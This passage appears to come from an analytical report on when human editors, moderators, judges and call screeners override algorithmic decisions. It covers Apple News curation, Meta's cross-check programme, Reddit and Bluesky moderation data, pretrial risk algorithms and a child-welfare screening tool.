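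This supports the 2018 claim by Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, that human editors would keep out "content that strictly has the goal of enraging people". But the audit compares two sections with different purposes, and the editors were not correcting the trending list, so it does not measure the effect of an override. Editors can also concentrate attention on a few publishers. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite an earlier count of Apple's Top Stories in the UK, in which six publishers supplied 75 per cent of the articles.

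### A recommender with more variety than its editors

A study at the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad found the opposite. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) compared the five stories that the newspaper's editors highlighted on the front page with the five that a recommender ranked highest for each of 115 readers. It measured a list's diversity as the average difference between each pair of its stories. The recommender's lists were more varied by newspaper section (0.74 against 0.60) and slightly more varied in wording. The editors' lists had a wider range of authors, probably because the recommender had learned to favour writers the reader already liked.

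The biggest difference was in how much of the newspaper's daily output of about 70 articles reached readers. The editors' lists covered 30 per cent of it. One reader's recommendations covered only 12 per cent, but all readers' recommendations together covered 77 per cent, because different people received different stories.

The readers' own clicks also became more varied by section after the recommender was introduced. This evidence is weaker because Lu and colleagues compared July with August without a control group and invited only very active readers. The newspaper was also testing other changes to its front page at the same time.

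These results fit with Apple's once it is clear what each study counted.

| Study | What the algorithm did | What was diverse or narrow | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandy and Diakopoulos | Made one popularity list for everyone | Publishers featured over two months | Editors |
| Lu and colleagues | Made a separate list for each reader | Sections within five stories from one newspaper | Algorithm |
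| Claussen and colleagues | Chose one story for each reader | Subjects each reader clicked over five months | Editor |

A popularity list sends everyone to the same few big stories, most of them from big publishers. A personalized list spreads readers across the archive, though each reader may see less of it. The editors' tasks also differed. Apple's staff chose among many publishers and could divide the slots between them, while the Dutch editors picked the day's five most important stories for financial news readers, and on many days those stories will cover similar topics.

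The Dutch and German findings on reading behaviour are harder to reconcile, since personal recommendations seem to have widened what people read in one case and narrowed it in the other. The German finding is stronger evidence of cause because it rests on random assignment. But it may not apply to the Dutch site, which put recommendations in new sections of the page rather than in places the editors filled.

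The Dutch team went on to build an editorial value into the ranking. Its journalists wanted the list to stay fresh, so Lu and colleagues changed the score for some of 1,108 readers:

new score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × recency

This is a rule-level override. The lists became fresher, and the recommender's accuracy in predicting clicks did not change significantly. But accuracy fell slightly in two of the three parts of the site, and a two-week test could easily have missed a small loss.

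### The dispute over Apple News

In 2026 Apple's editors faced much the same charge as Facebook's curators had ten years earlier. The Media Research Center, a conservative American group that monitors news organizations for bias, sorted the top stories on Apple News each morning in January by the political rating that the firm AllSides gives each outlet. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports that the group counted 620 stories, of which 440 came from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist ones and none from right-leaning ones. *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March*, on the group's own site NewsBusters, describes the method: researchers looked at the top 20 stories at about 8.30 a.m. Eastern time each day.

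On 11 February Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, wrote to Cook about the reports. The agency was already drafting a letter when the study began to circulate, according to Semafor's *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*. Ferguson acknowledged that the FTC cannot require a company to curate news by ideology, Reuters reported. His argument was that the selection might deceive or harm consumers. The FTC's notice of the letter lists three situations in which favouring or suppressing news for its politics may break the law:

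- It conflicts with the company's terms of service.
- It is contrary to what consumers reasonably expect, so that failing to disclose it misleads them.
- It causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) quotes Ferguson describing the alleged favouritism as happening "unbeknownst to its users". This amounts to accusing Apple of passing off its own discretion as neutral. MRC's president, David Bozell, made the accusation more directly when he told The Washington Times (2026) that the app presents itself as "this neutral news platform". But Apple had never hidden that people choose its Top Stories, and Cook had publicly defended the practice. The accusation therefore depends on Apple having an undisclosed political preference, which a count of outlets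 can suggest but not establish.

R Street Institute's *The Federal Trade Commission Should Not Be the Ideological Speech Police* objects that the letter announced no formal investigation and identified no breach of the law or of Apple's terms, yet implied that Apple should change its selection or risk enforcement. Tech Policy Press points out that the FTC was relying on one organization's research into media bias while investigating another that does such research. The White House described all 620 stories as coming from left-leaning organizations, though MRC had counted 440 from such organizations.

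MRC found that eight of the 530 rated stories in February came from right-leaning outlets, and its vice-president Dan Schneider called the small rise a response to the letter, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*. In March Bozell asked the FTC to investigate. In November Heather Moon's *60 to 1* (2026) published MRC's figures for a full year, in which 4,832 of 6,849 stories from rated outlets came from the left and 81 from the right. Loranger's *MRC Urges FTC To Open Formal Investigation Into Apple News Bias* (2026) reported that the group called for a formal investigation on 2 December. The same day, AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) replied that MRC did not understand how the service works and that MRC's own method was producing the pattern.

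The method has serious weaknesses. It rates outlets and ignores the content of their stories. MRC Free Speech America (2026) includes The Athletic, a sports site owned by The New York Times, among the outlets that Apple favoured, so a match report counts as much as a political column. The group itself has treated an outlet's rating as a poor guide to a story's slant. In NewsBusters' *99 to 3*, it complained that Apple's two stories on the Iran war from right-leaning outlets had headlines that put Trump's war effort in a negative light. Fox Business noted that editors choose only part of the feed and an algorithm chooses the rest, so a count of the top 20 stories cannot show whether editors or the algorithm caused the imbalance.

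### Choosing a baseline

Still, 81 stories out of 6,849 is a very small number, and AllSides, which supplied the ratings, also finds a strong tilt. In AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026), outlets on the left supplied 50 per cent of the articles in 2025 and outlets on the right 2 per cent. Whether this amounts to bias by Apple's editors depends on how many right-leaning stories an unbiased selection would contain. The answer changes enormously with the baseline:

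| Baseline for right-leaning outlets | Stories expected in the year | MRC's count of 81 is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of available stories (hypothetical) | 68 | slightly more than expected |
| 10% of available stories (hypothetical) | 685 | about an eighth |
| Their share of Apple's Trending Stories, 2.9% | 196 | about two-fifths |
| Their share of Google News, 3.8% | 259 | about a third |
| An even split between left, centre and right | 2,283 | about one twenty-eighth |

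The hypothetical rows stand for the stories that Apple's editors could have chosen. AppleInsider argued in February that centrist and left-of-centre outlets are the main users of Apple News and that few of the most extreme outlets publish there. If so, a low share for the right partly reflects publishers' decisions. Apple's rules also limit the choice, since editors feature only articles in the company's own format, according to Bandy and Diakopoulos. This baseline is the fairest to the editors, but AppleInsider gave no count of the available stories, so its argument doesn't establish whether 1 per cent or 10 per cent is more accurate.

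Clicks are another possible baseline. AllSides' *Apple News* gives an earlier breakdown of the Trending Stories section, where left-leaning outlets had 39 per cent of the stories and right-leaning outlets had 2 per cent, or 2.9 per cent excluding unrated outlets. Google News, which ranks stories automatically, shows a similar pattern in MRC's own year-long count, with 68 per cent from the left against Apple's 71 per cent. MRC reports left-to-right ratios of 18 to 1 for Google and 60 to 1 for Apple, but nearly all of that difference comes from the small number of right-leaning stories, 239 on Google and 81 on Apple. Much of the tilt therefore appears even where no editor chooses each story. The algorithms are not necessarily neutral, since people can click only on what an app shows them, and Apple News users may not resemble the public.

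MRC's complaints imply something closer to an even split. The White House says that aggregators should "proportionately feature all kinds of news" but does not specify the proportion. An even split is easy to check and protects minority views, but if few right-leaning outlets publish in the app, a third of the places would go to a handful of them regardless of the quality of their stories.

Source quality is another baseline. *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (Moon, 2026) reports that both services favour outlets that score well with Ad Fontes and NewsGuard, two companies that rate news sources. MRC presents this as further evidence of imbalance, but the same pattern would be expected if editors were trying to choose reliable sources. Deciding between these readings would require an independent check of the ratings.

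The best test of Apple's editors would be a blind check, which Facebook's curators also needed. An outsider could remove the outlets' names from the stories that publishers pitch each day and have people with different political views judge which were newsworthy. Apple would have to supply the pitches, including the ones its editors rejected.

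## Human review of automated moderation

Apple's editors have no written rule for which stories belong at the top, but content moderators, who remove, hide or label posts that break a platform's rules, do have written standards. Moderators can't read every post, so software makes most of the first decisions. The Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up to examine its moderation, reported in its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day on Facebook and Instagram. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day.

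A person can override an automated removal before or after it takes effect. If the review comes first, the post stays up during the check, and readers keep seeing a harmful post if the software was right. If the review comes afterwards, through an appeal or the platform's own search for errors, the delay affects the author instead, because a harmless post removed by mistake stays hidden until someone restores it.

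### Cross-check: review before removal

Meta's cross-check programme delays the removal of certain posts until a person has reviewed them. It became notorious in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Earlier that year, Meta had asked its Oversight Board to review the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. The referral did not mention cross-check, and Meta described the programme only after the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had received special treatment.

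The older part of cross-check, as the Oversight Board described it, protected accounts on lists that Meta's staff kept. The lists included:

- government and civic figures
- people caught up in major world events
- media organizations, businesses and creators
- accounts that Meta had often penalized by mistake
- accounts where an error could cause legal trouble
- accounts with posts already under review

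A business could qualify through the revenue it brought in. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to step in to fix a mistake, which favoured people who could get the chief executive's attention.

When software or a moderator flagged a post from a listed account, the post could go through five stages:

1. The original flag marked the post as breaking a rule.
2. A regional team of employees and contractors, who knew the language and the local context, reviewed it.
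3. A central group called the Early Response Team reviewed it again. This team could make exceptions, for instance for newsworthy posts, but it relied on the regional team for translation and context.
4. In hard or risky cases, policy specialists joined in, along with the legal, communications and public policy staff.
5. In rare cases, the company's senior leaders decided.

A post was removed only if both the regional team and the Early Response Team confirmed the flag. If any reviewer found no violation, the process stopped and the post stayed up. Suppose each team judges 90 per cent of posts correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They wrongly remove a harmless post only if both are wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But they remove a harmful post only if both are right, which happens 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so 19 per cent of harmful posts stay up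 permanently. Meta told the Board that preventing wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship".

While a post waited, anyone could still see, like and share it. Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation, but a final decision took more than five days on average. It took about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta acknowledged that most views come soon after a post goes up, so many of these removals came too late to prevent most of the views.

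The Board's best-known example is the footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The Guardian reported that the video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views, and Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. Meta told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account but had only removed the content.

In 2021 Meta added a queue open to posts from any account. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker scored flagged posts by the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the planned penalty, the probability that the flag was wrong, and the expected audience. Reviewers turned to this queue only after reviewing posts from the listed accounts.

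| | Listed accounts | Posts that the ranker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person always review the post? | Yes | No |
| If reviewers are too busy | The post stays up until they reach it | Meta removes it after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts that broke no rule | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

The same shortage of reviewers therefore kept listed accounts' posts up and took other people's posts down. Suppose the ranker chooses 1,000 posts, and reviewers reach 400 and clear 70 per cent of those, or 280. If the other 600 are similar, Meta removes about 420 harmless posts that its own software had selected for review. The true number would probably be somewhat lower, since the reviewed posts are supposed to be the most likely mistakes.

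Meta exempted some accounts from particular rules, mostly those on spam and impersonation, with no reviewer needed. It called these exemptions "technical corrections", and they blocked about a thousand enforcement actions a day. Like the exemptions for large accounts on X, they are rule-level overrides.

### The Board's charge and Meta's defence

Meta presented cross-check as a way to protect speech such as journalists' reports on banned organizations, hate speech reposted to condemn it, and photographs of breastfeeding or breast surgery. The Oversight Board agreed that software wrongly removes such posts, but found the programme "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Meta had a team to make sure that every eligible government official was on the lists, but no systematic way to find journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada had 9 per cent of Facebook's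 monthly users but 20 per cent of the listed accounts, and 42 per cent of the posts reviewed through the lists came from there. Revenue per user in the two countries was about 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region.

The Board could not check who was on the lists because Meta refused to share them, citing privacy law. Almost five months after the Board's first request, Meta supplied limited data without names.

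The Board also called Meta's claim that the same policies apply to everyone misleading. Through cross-check, only about 0.01 per cent of flagged content reached the reviewers who could apply every policy and exception. At 100 million enforcement attempts a day, that is about 10,000 posts, compared with a million daily mistakes in the Board's example. The same written rules applied to everyone, but listed accounts were guaranteed a reviewer who could make exceptions to them. Describing the results as equal enforcement hides that discretion.

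It is unknown whether the extra reviews produced better decisions. Meta judged the programme by its "overturn rate", the share of posts that reviewers found broke no rule. If reviewers cleared every post, including any that broke the rules, the rate would be 100 per cent. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether the final decisions were right.

Meta argued in its published reply that giving people a voice serves both its business and its human rights duties, so the two are hard to separate. It accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It promised to clear the backlog and, where possible, to separate business accounts from public-interest ones and use reviewers who speak the relevant language. It also said that it already removed some "extremely high severity content" before the extra review, whereas the Board had understood that such posts stayed up until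 the review was complete.

Meta refused to mark protected accounts publicly, to let people apply for protection, or to tell users who report a post that it gets special procedures. It argued that marked accounts would attract attackers and that people would exploit the system. That argument is reasonable for a dissident, but much weaker for a government ministry or a large advertiser. The Board had asked Meta to require marks only for categories such as officials, candidates, media and business partners, and to let everyone else choose. Without the marks, outsiders can't ask why a particular account has protection.

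### Cross-check in 2026

Meta renamed the list-based part of cross-check Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026) takes its figures from New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. The lists seem to have grown from 13,500 people, groups and pages in the United States in November 2020 to more than 799,000 by 29 August 2025, but Meta reorganized them in between, so the two counts may not cover the same thing. The growth could mean that many more ordinary accounts now get protection, or that the queue has become longer, depending on who joined and how many reviewers Meta added.

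At the trial in September 2026, the state played a recorded interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said under oath that he had not seen the list. He was also unsure whether Meta had adopted the Board's recommendations. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that he strongly disputed that the list undercut Facebook's public statements that it removed violating content without exception.

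The jury found 43,899,720 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, and in October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Vanian (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico*, reports that the full amount would have been $219.5 billion and that Meta expects to win on appeal. Rijo notes that the longest passage of the written judgment is about cross-check, but the case also covered Facebook's handling of personal data, so nobody can say how much of the penalty is due to the programme. The state complained that Facebook had misled its users, so the gap between the list and the company's promises mattered more than the extra reviews.

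### Appeals and corrections after removal

Meta also uses a system called High-Impact False Positive Override to find removals that may be wrong and queue them for a person to check. In January 2022, Meta removed an Indian newspaper's post reporting a Taliban announcement that girls' schools would reopen. The newspaper appealed, a reviewer upheld the removal, and the post then entered the override queue. According to the Oversight Board's decision, nobody reviewed it there because Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to the queue and the post did not have high priority. The Board lists the case among several that Meta recognized as errors only after the Board had raised them.

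Meta has since been reducing the role of people in moderation. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company said that newer AI models would need less human review in areas that are easy to automate, leaving people to concentrate on the hardest cases. It began to deploy these systems in 2026. That July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban was often through more AI. EU law gives users the right to an appeal that isn't decided by automation alone. Elsewhere, a second program that checks the first may correct mistakes, but it isn't a human override.

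### What moderators restored on Reddit

Some Reddit communities publish their moderation logs, which show what people do after software has acted. Volunteers run these communities with the help of bots such as AutoModerator, which can remove any comment that contains a listed word. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million removals and approvals in 24 communities over the five years to November 2022. They classed a case as disputed when two or more moderators took conflicting actions on the same comment. They report 578,251 disputed cases, about one in seven, and 46 per cent of the disputed cases involved a bot.

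In 93 per cent of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed the comment and the person restored it. Many of the bots' mistakes were crude. For example, a filter meant to block discussion of transgender topics removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the filter matched the letters "tren".

The 93 per cent figure leaves out removals that everyone accepted, so it doesn't mean that 93 per cent of the bots' removals were wrong. The figure is also high almost by definition. A dispute requires somebody to reverse the first action, and when a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95 per cent of the time.

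In the full log, bots took about 1.9 million actions and were involved in about 267,000 disputes, or roughly one dispute for every seven bot actions. This ratio is not an error rate, because it includes approvals that were part of the plan and misses wrongful removals that nobody noticed. One community's bot, for example, posted a notice that it was filtering all comments by default, so a moderator who approves a comment there is not correcting a mistake. Measuring how often the bots were wrong would require checking a random sample of all their removals.

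The totals also need some caution. Alipour and colleagues say that 87 per cent of disputes went from a bot to a person, but this is impossible if only 46 per cent of the same disputes involved a bot. The two figures must therefore count different things.

In 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions by two moderators, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting newer colleagues. That may be true, but the study treats the final action as correct, so whoever acted last is counted as right. New volunteers may also be reluctant to reverse a senior colleague, and the logs don't show whether either moderator was favouring one side of an argument.

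The study also tested how well a language model could predict the final decision from a comment's text. Disputes between people were harder to predict than undisputed decisions, while cases where people had reversed a bot were comparatively easy. Much of the volunteers' work correcting bots was therefore simple, and better software might have made it unnecessary.

### Why hate speech still needs reviewers

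Hate speech moderation is harder to automate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. About 0.29 per cent were hateful under Twitter's policy, and 80 per cent of those were still online five months later.

They then tested whether software could have done the job alone. Each classifier gives a tweet a score, and the platform removes everything above a threshold. At a low threshold the software removed many harmless tweets, and at a high one it missed much of the hate. GPT-5.1, a large language model released in 2025, caught most of the hate but also flagged many harmless tweets. The classifiers often confused hate with swearing and insults that did not target a protected group, or with tweets that quoted hateful language to discuss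 it. Newer models may do better, but even the human annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful.

The scores were a good way to order tweets for review, though they were poor grounds for removal. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets, about 290 would be hateful, and a reviewer who read the 3,200 highest-scoring ones would find about 145 of them. Removing all 3,200 automatically would take down about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one, but a reviewer can leave the harmless ones up. When software chooses what people review, the number of available reviewers limits enforcement.

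Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness combined with engagement in their first ten minutes, and reviewers worked down the list. With the number of moderators X reported, the system prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate speech across six languages. These moderators made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Preventing most of the exposure would have taken about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic.

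Preventing 80 per cent of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue, which suggests that the shortage of moderators is largely a result of how the company chooses to spend its money. The estimate uses one day's tweets and assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears. The staffing figures date from late 2023, when the company had a new owner.

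### Estimating human involvement from delays

Platforms seldom reveal which moderation decisions a person made. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, publishes every label that its moderation service attaches to a post, with the time. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) covers 10.6 million of these labels from 2025 and measures how long after each post the label appeared. It infers that software applied the labels that appeared within seconds, and that people were probably involved in those that took hours or days.

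| Label | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds |
| Porn | 5.5 seconds |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours |
| Rude | 8.4 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days |

Bluesky's report on 2025 confirms that people applied the "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" labels. It seems to contradict the method on sexual drawings, where the median delay was 10.8 days although the report says that people applied none of those labels. An earlier Bluesky report explains that the service mostly used that label when artists appealed because software had mistaken their drawings for something else, so the delay reflected a correction.

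The delay before a takedown includes the time before anyone reported the post, so a long delay doesn't prove that a person spent long on the decision. Half of the takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, a narrow range for a queue that people work through. This pattern could equally reflect a scheduled process.

Singh and colleagues also checked the quality of the labels by judging 1,000 labelled posts themselves. They agreed that 90 per cent of the posts with automated labels were harmful, compared with 76 per cent of those with manual labels. The manual figure may be too low, since many of those posts were replies and the researchers did not see the conversation. In 1,000 random posts they found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of these, all automatically, but had not labelled the other 21, which included every post of the kinds that people were supposed to label.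 The sample is small, but this result would be expected if moderators mostly see the posts that users report.

### Who gets a second look

A platform that cannot review everything has to rank posts for review. Suppose a reviewer has time to check one of two flagged posts. A celebrity's post has an expected million views and a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. A local reporter's post has an expected 5,000 views and an 80 per cent chance. If the platform wants to correct the most mistakes, it ranks by the chance of a mistake, and the reporter comes first. If it wants to save the most views, it multiplies that chance by the audience, and the celebrity comes first, with an expected loss of 100,000 views against 4,000.

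Real queues involve similar choices. Tonneau and colleagues gave more weight to tweets that were already drawing reactions. This reduces total exposure but puts a threat seen only by its target near the back of the queue. Meta's ranker used both the sensitivity of the account and the likelihood of a mistake. A queue that depends on user reports favours people whose followers complain on their behalf, and an organized group can fill it with complaints about an opponent.

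Thresholds also keep some posts from reaching reviewers, who then can't correct the software's mistakes. Singh and colleagues searched for harmful images that Bluesky's software had missed and found 36. The software had detected something suspicious in 22 of them, but their scores were just below the cut-off. The staff who set the threshold and the order of the queue therefore decide many cases that no reviewer sees, even when the platform can truthfully say that people review its software's decisions.

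## When overrides correct errors and when they add them

Meta counted how often its reviewers cleared a flagged post, but it had no measure of whether those decisions were correct. Overrides fix some errors and create others, so judging whether they improve a system requires counting both.

### A test for yes-or-no decisions

Take decisions with two possible answers, such as release or detain, and suppose that someone can later find out which answer was right. The system is right with probability a. People override a share r of its outputs, and a share h of those overrides is right. With only two answers, an override is right exactly when the system was wrong. Each right override therefore adds a correct decision, and each wrong one removes a correct decision that the system had already made:

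accuracy with overrides = a + rh − r(1 − h) = a + r(2h − 1)

Suppose the system makes 100 decisions, 80 of them correct, and people override 20.

| Share of overrides that are right (h) | Errors fixed | Errors added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 8 | 84% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.45 | 9 | 11 | 78% |
| 0.20 (overriding at random) | 4 | 16 | 68% |

The last row has h = 0.20 because the system is wrong a fifth of the time, so a fifth of the outputs that someone overrides at random will be errors. The override rate is the same in every row, so the rate alone is little help in judging whether overrides correct errors or add them.

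Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, however good the system is. But a better system makes fewer errors, so they are harder to find. When the system is right 80 per cent of the time, people have to find its errors at more than 2.5 times the rate they would by choosing cases at random. When it is right 95 per cent of the time, the figure rises to more than ten times.

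Sometimes the override rate is high enough to show that overrides are lowering accuracy. If a system makes five errors in 100 decisions and people override 20, at most five of those overrides can be right, so accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 85 per cent at best. In general, overrides must lower accuracy whenever r is greater than 2(1 − a), where r is the override rate and a is the system's accuracy.

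If there are more than two possible answers, a person can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. Overrides improve accuracy only if they fix more errors than they add.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let F be the cost of the mistake that an override might fix and M the cost of the mistake it might make. The override is worth making if hF is greater than (1 − h)M, which means

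h > M / (F + M)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides reduce harm overall when they are right more than half the time. But if ignoring a call about a child in danger is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary visit to a family, a call screener who overrides a recommendation not to investigate only needs to be right more than 10 per cent of the time. One who overrides a recommendation to investigate needs to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

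Overrides can therefore lower accuracy and still reduce harm. In the third row of the table, people fixed nine errors and added 11. If each added error did one unit of harm and each fixed error would have done four, the overrides prevented 36 units and caused 11.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a person's overrides are good. A judge who jails more people than the software recommends may be bad at predicting who will miss a hearing. But the judge may also predict well and consider a missed hearing more serious than the software's designers did.

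### The outcomes nobody sees

Checking overrides in court is harder than the formula implies because some outcomes are never observed. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software recommended jailing, the court learns whether the defendant returns, but if the judge jails someone the software recommended releasing, no one learns whether that person would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label.

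Testing the software only on defendants whom judges released can bias simple comparisons. If the judges had spotted and jailed the most dangerous people with low scores, the software would look more accurate than it is, because the data would omit its worst mistakes.

To get round this problem, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first adjusted for differences in strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and overrides it only to release more or fewer people, will match it exactly, so a judge who does worse has released the wrong people.

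That still left some defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge had jailed. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to estimate what these people would have done if released. Under the rota, it was largely chance whether a defendant came before a strict or lenient judge, so each judge saw a similar mix of people.

The algorithm would have released every defendant scoring below a given cut-off, and judges who released different shares of that group provide a way to estimate how many would then have got into trouble. In an invented example, judges who release 80 per cent of the group see 11 per cent of those released get into trouble, and judges who release 90 per cent see 12 per cent. Extending the line through these two points to 100 per cent gives an expected rate of 13 per cent for the algorithm. Repeating the calculation for other cut-offs gives the algorithm's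 result at every release rate. The extension is usually short because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and several other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. The researchers measured new offences by new arrests. The software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk and recommended jail for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

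Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges (standard error about six points) did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but this estimate is less precise. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main conclusions.

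The judges selected so poorly that the people they jailed seem to have been less risky than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9 per cent got into trouble, whereas an estimated 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have done so had everyone gone free. Since the judges released 83 per cent, these figures imply a rate of about 9 per cent for the defendants they jailed, though a small error in the 14.7 would change that a lot. Releasing everyone would still have increased offences and missed hearings, from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

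The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. These results weaken the objection that the judges had a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed hearings. A more serious limitation is that the judges had already seen the recommendation, so the figures don't show how well they would have done without it. Judges may also follow advice they doubt because it protects them from blame. This would fit Albright's finding in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient in borderline cases.

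### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Judges who did better on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness, which the study measured as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble. The differences in skill appear to be real, since judges who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

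The better judges did not override more or less often than the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other background predicted skill, including experience, political affiliation and a law degree.

To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group of judges using only the facts the algorithm had, such as age and prior arrests. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference therefore seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked.

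Some of that information was in the report that judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted trouble very well. They were more willing to release people for whom court staff had noted a specific danger, even though those notes did predict trouble. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

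The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant before them. When a person on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, a judge who handled that new case became harsher towards other defendants for several shifts. Release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and barely moved among the better ones. Across all judges, release rates fell by ten points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

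The better group in these comparisons includes every judge with less than a 90 per cent probability of being worse than the algorithm, so some of its members were probably just not clearly worse. Angelova and colleagues also warn that the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably. A court could not simply use this study to decide which judges should be allowed to override the algorithm.

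### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

People have done better at noticing when the software has broken down. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk to the children. Call screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

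The county later discovered and disclosed a software fault. Some database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct information about a family, so the screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen.

Screeners sent an investigator for 66 per cent of flagged calls, but for only 57 per cent of those the tool flagged by mistake. So they followed the tool less often when it was wrong, even though overriding a flag took extra effort.

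The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in the same range, which suggests that the screeners were right. The study has its own selective labels problem, since there are no findings for calls that nobody investigated. Opening a case is also another official's judgment, not a direct measure of harm to a child.

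Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, are more cautious about the mistaken flags. They had only 41 such calls, so a rate of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, which is larger than the gap the first paper reported. The fault was also not random, since some kinds of family were more likely to get a wrong score. When they compared the mistakenly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag, screeners seemed more likely to investigate the flagged ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to a case. Neither difference met the study's standard for statistical significance, but together they hint at automation bias. The screeners may have resisted mistaken flags somewhat and still given them too much weight.

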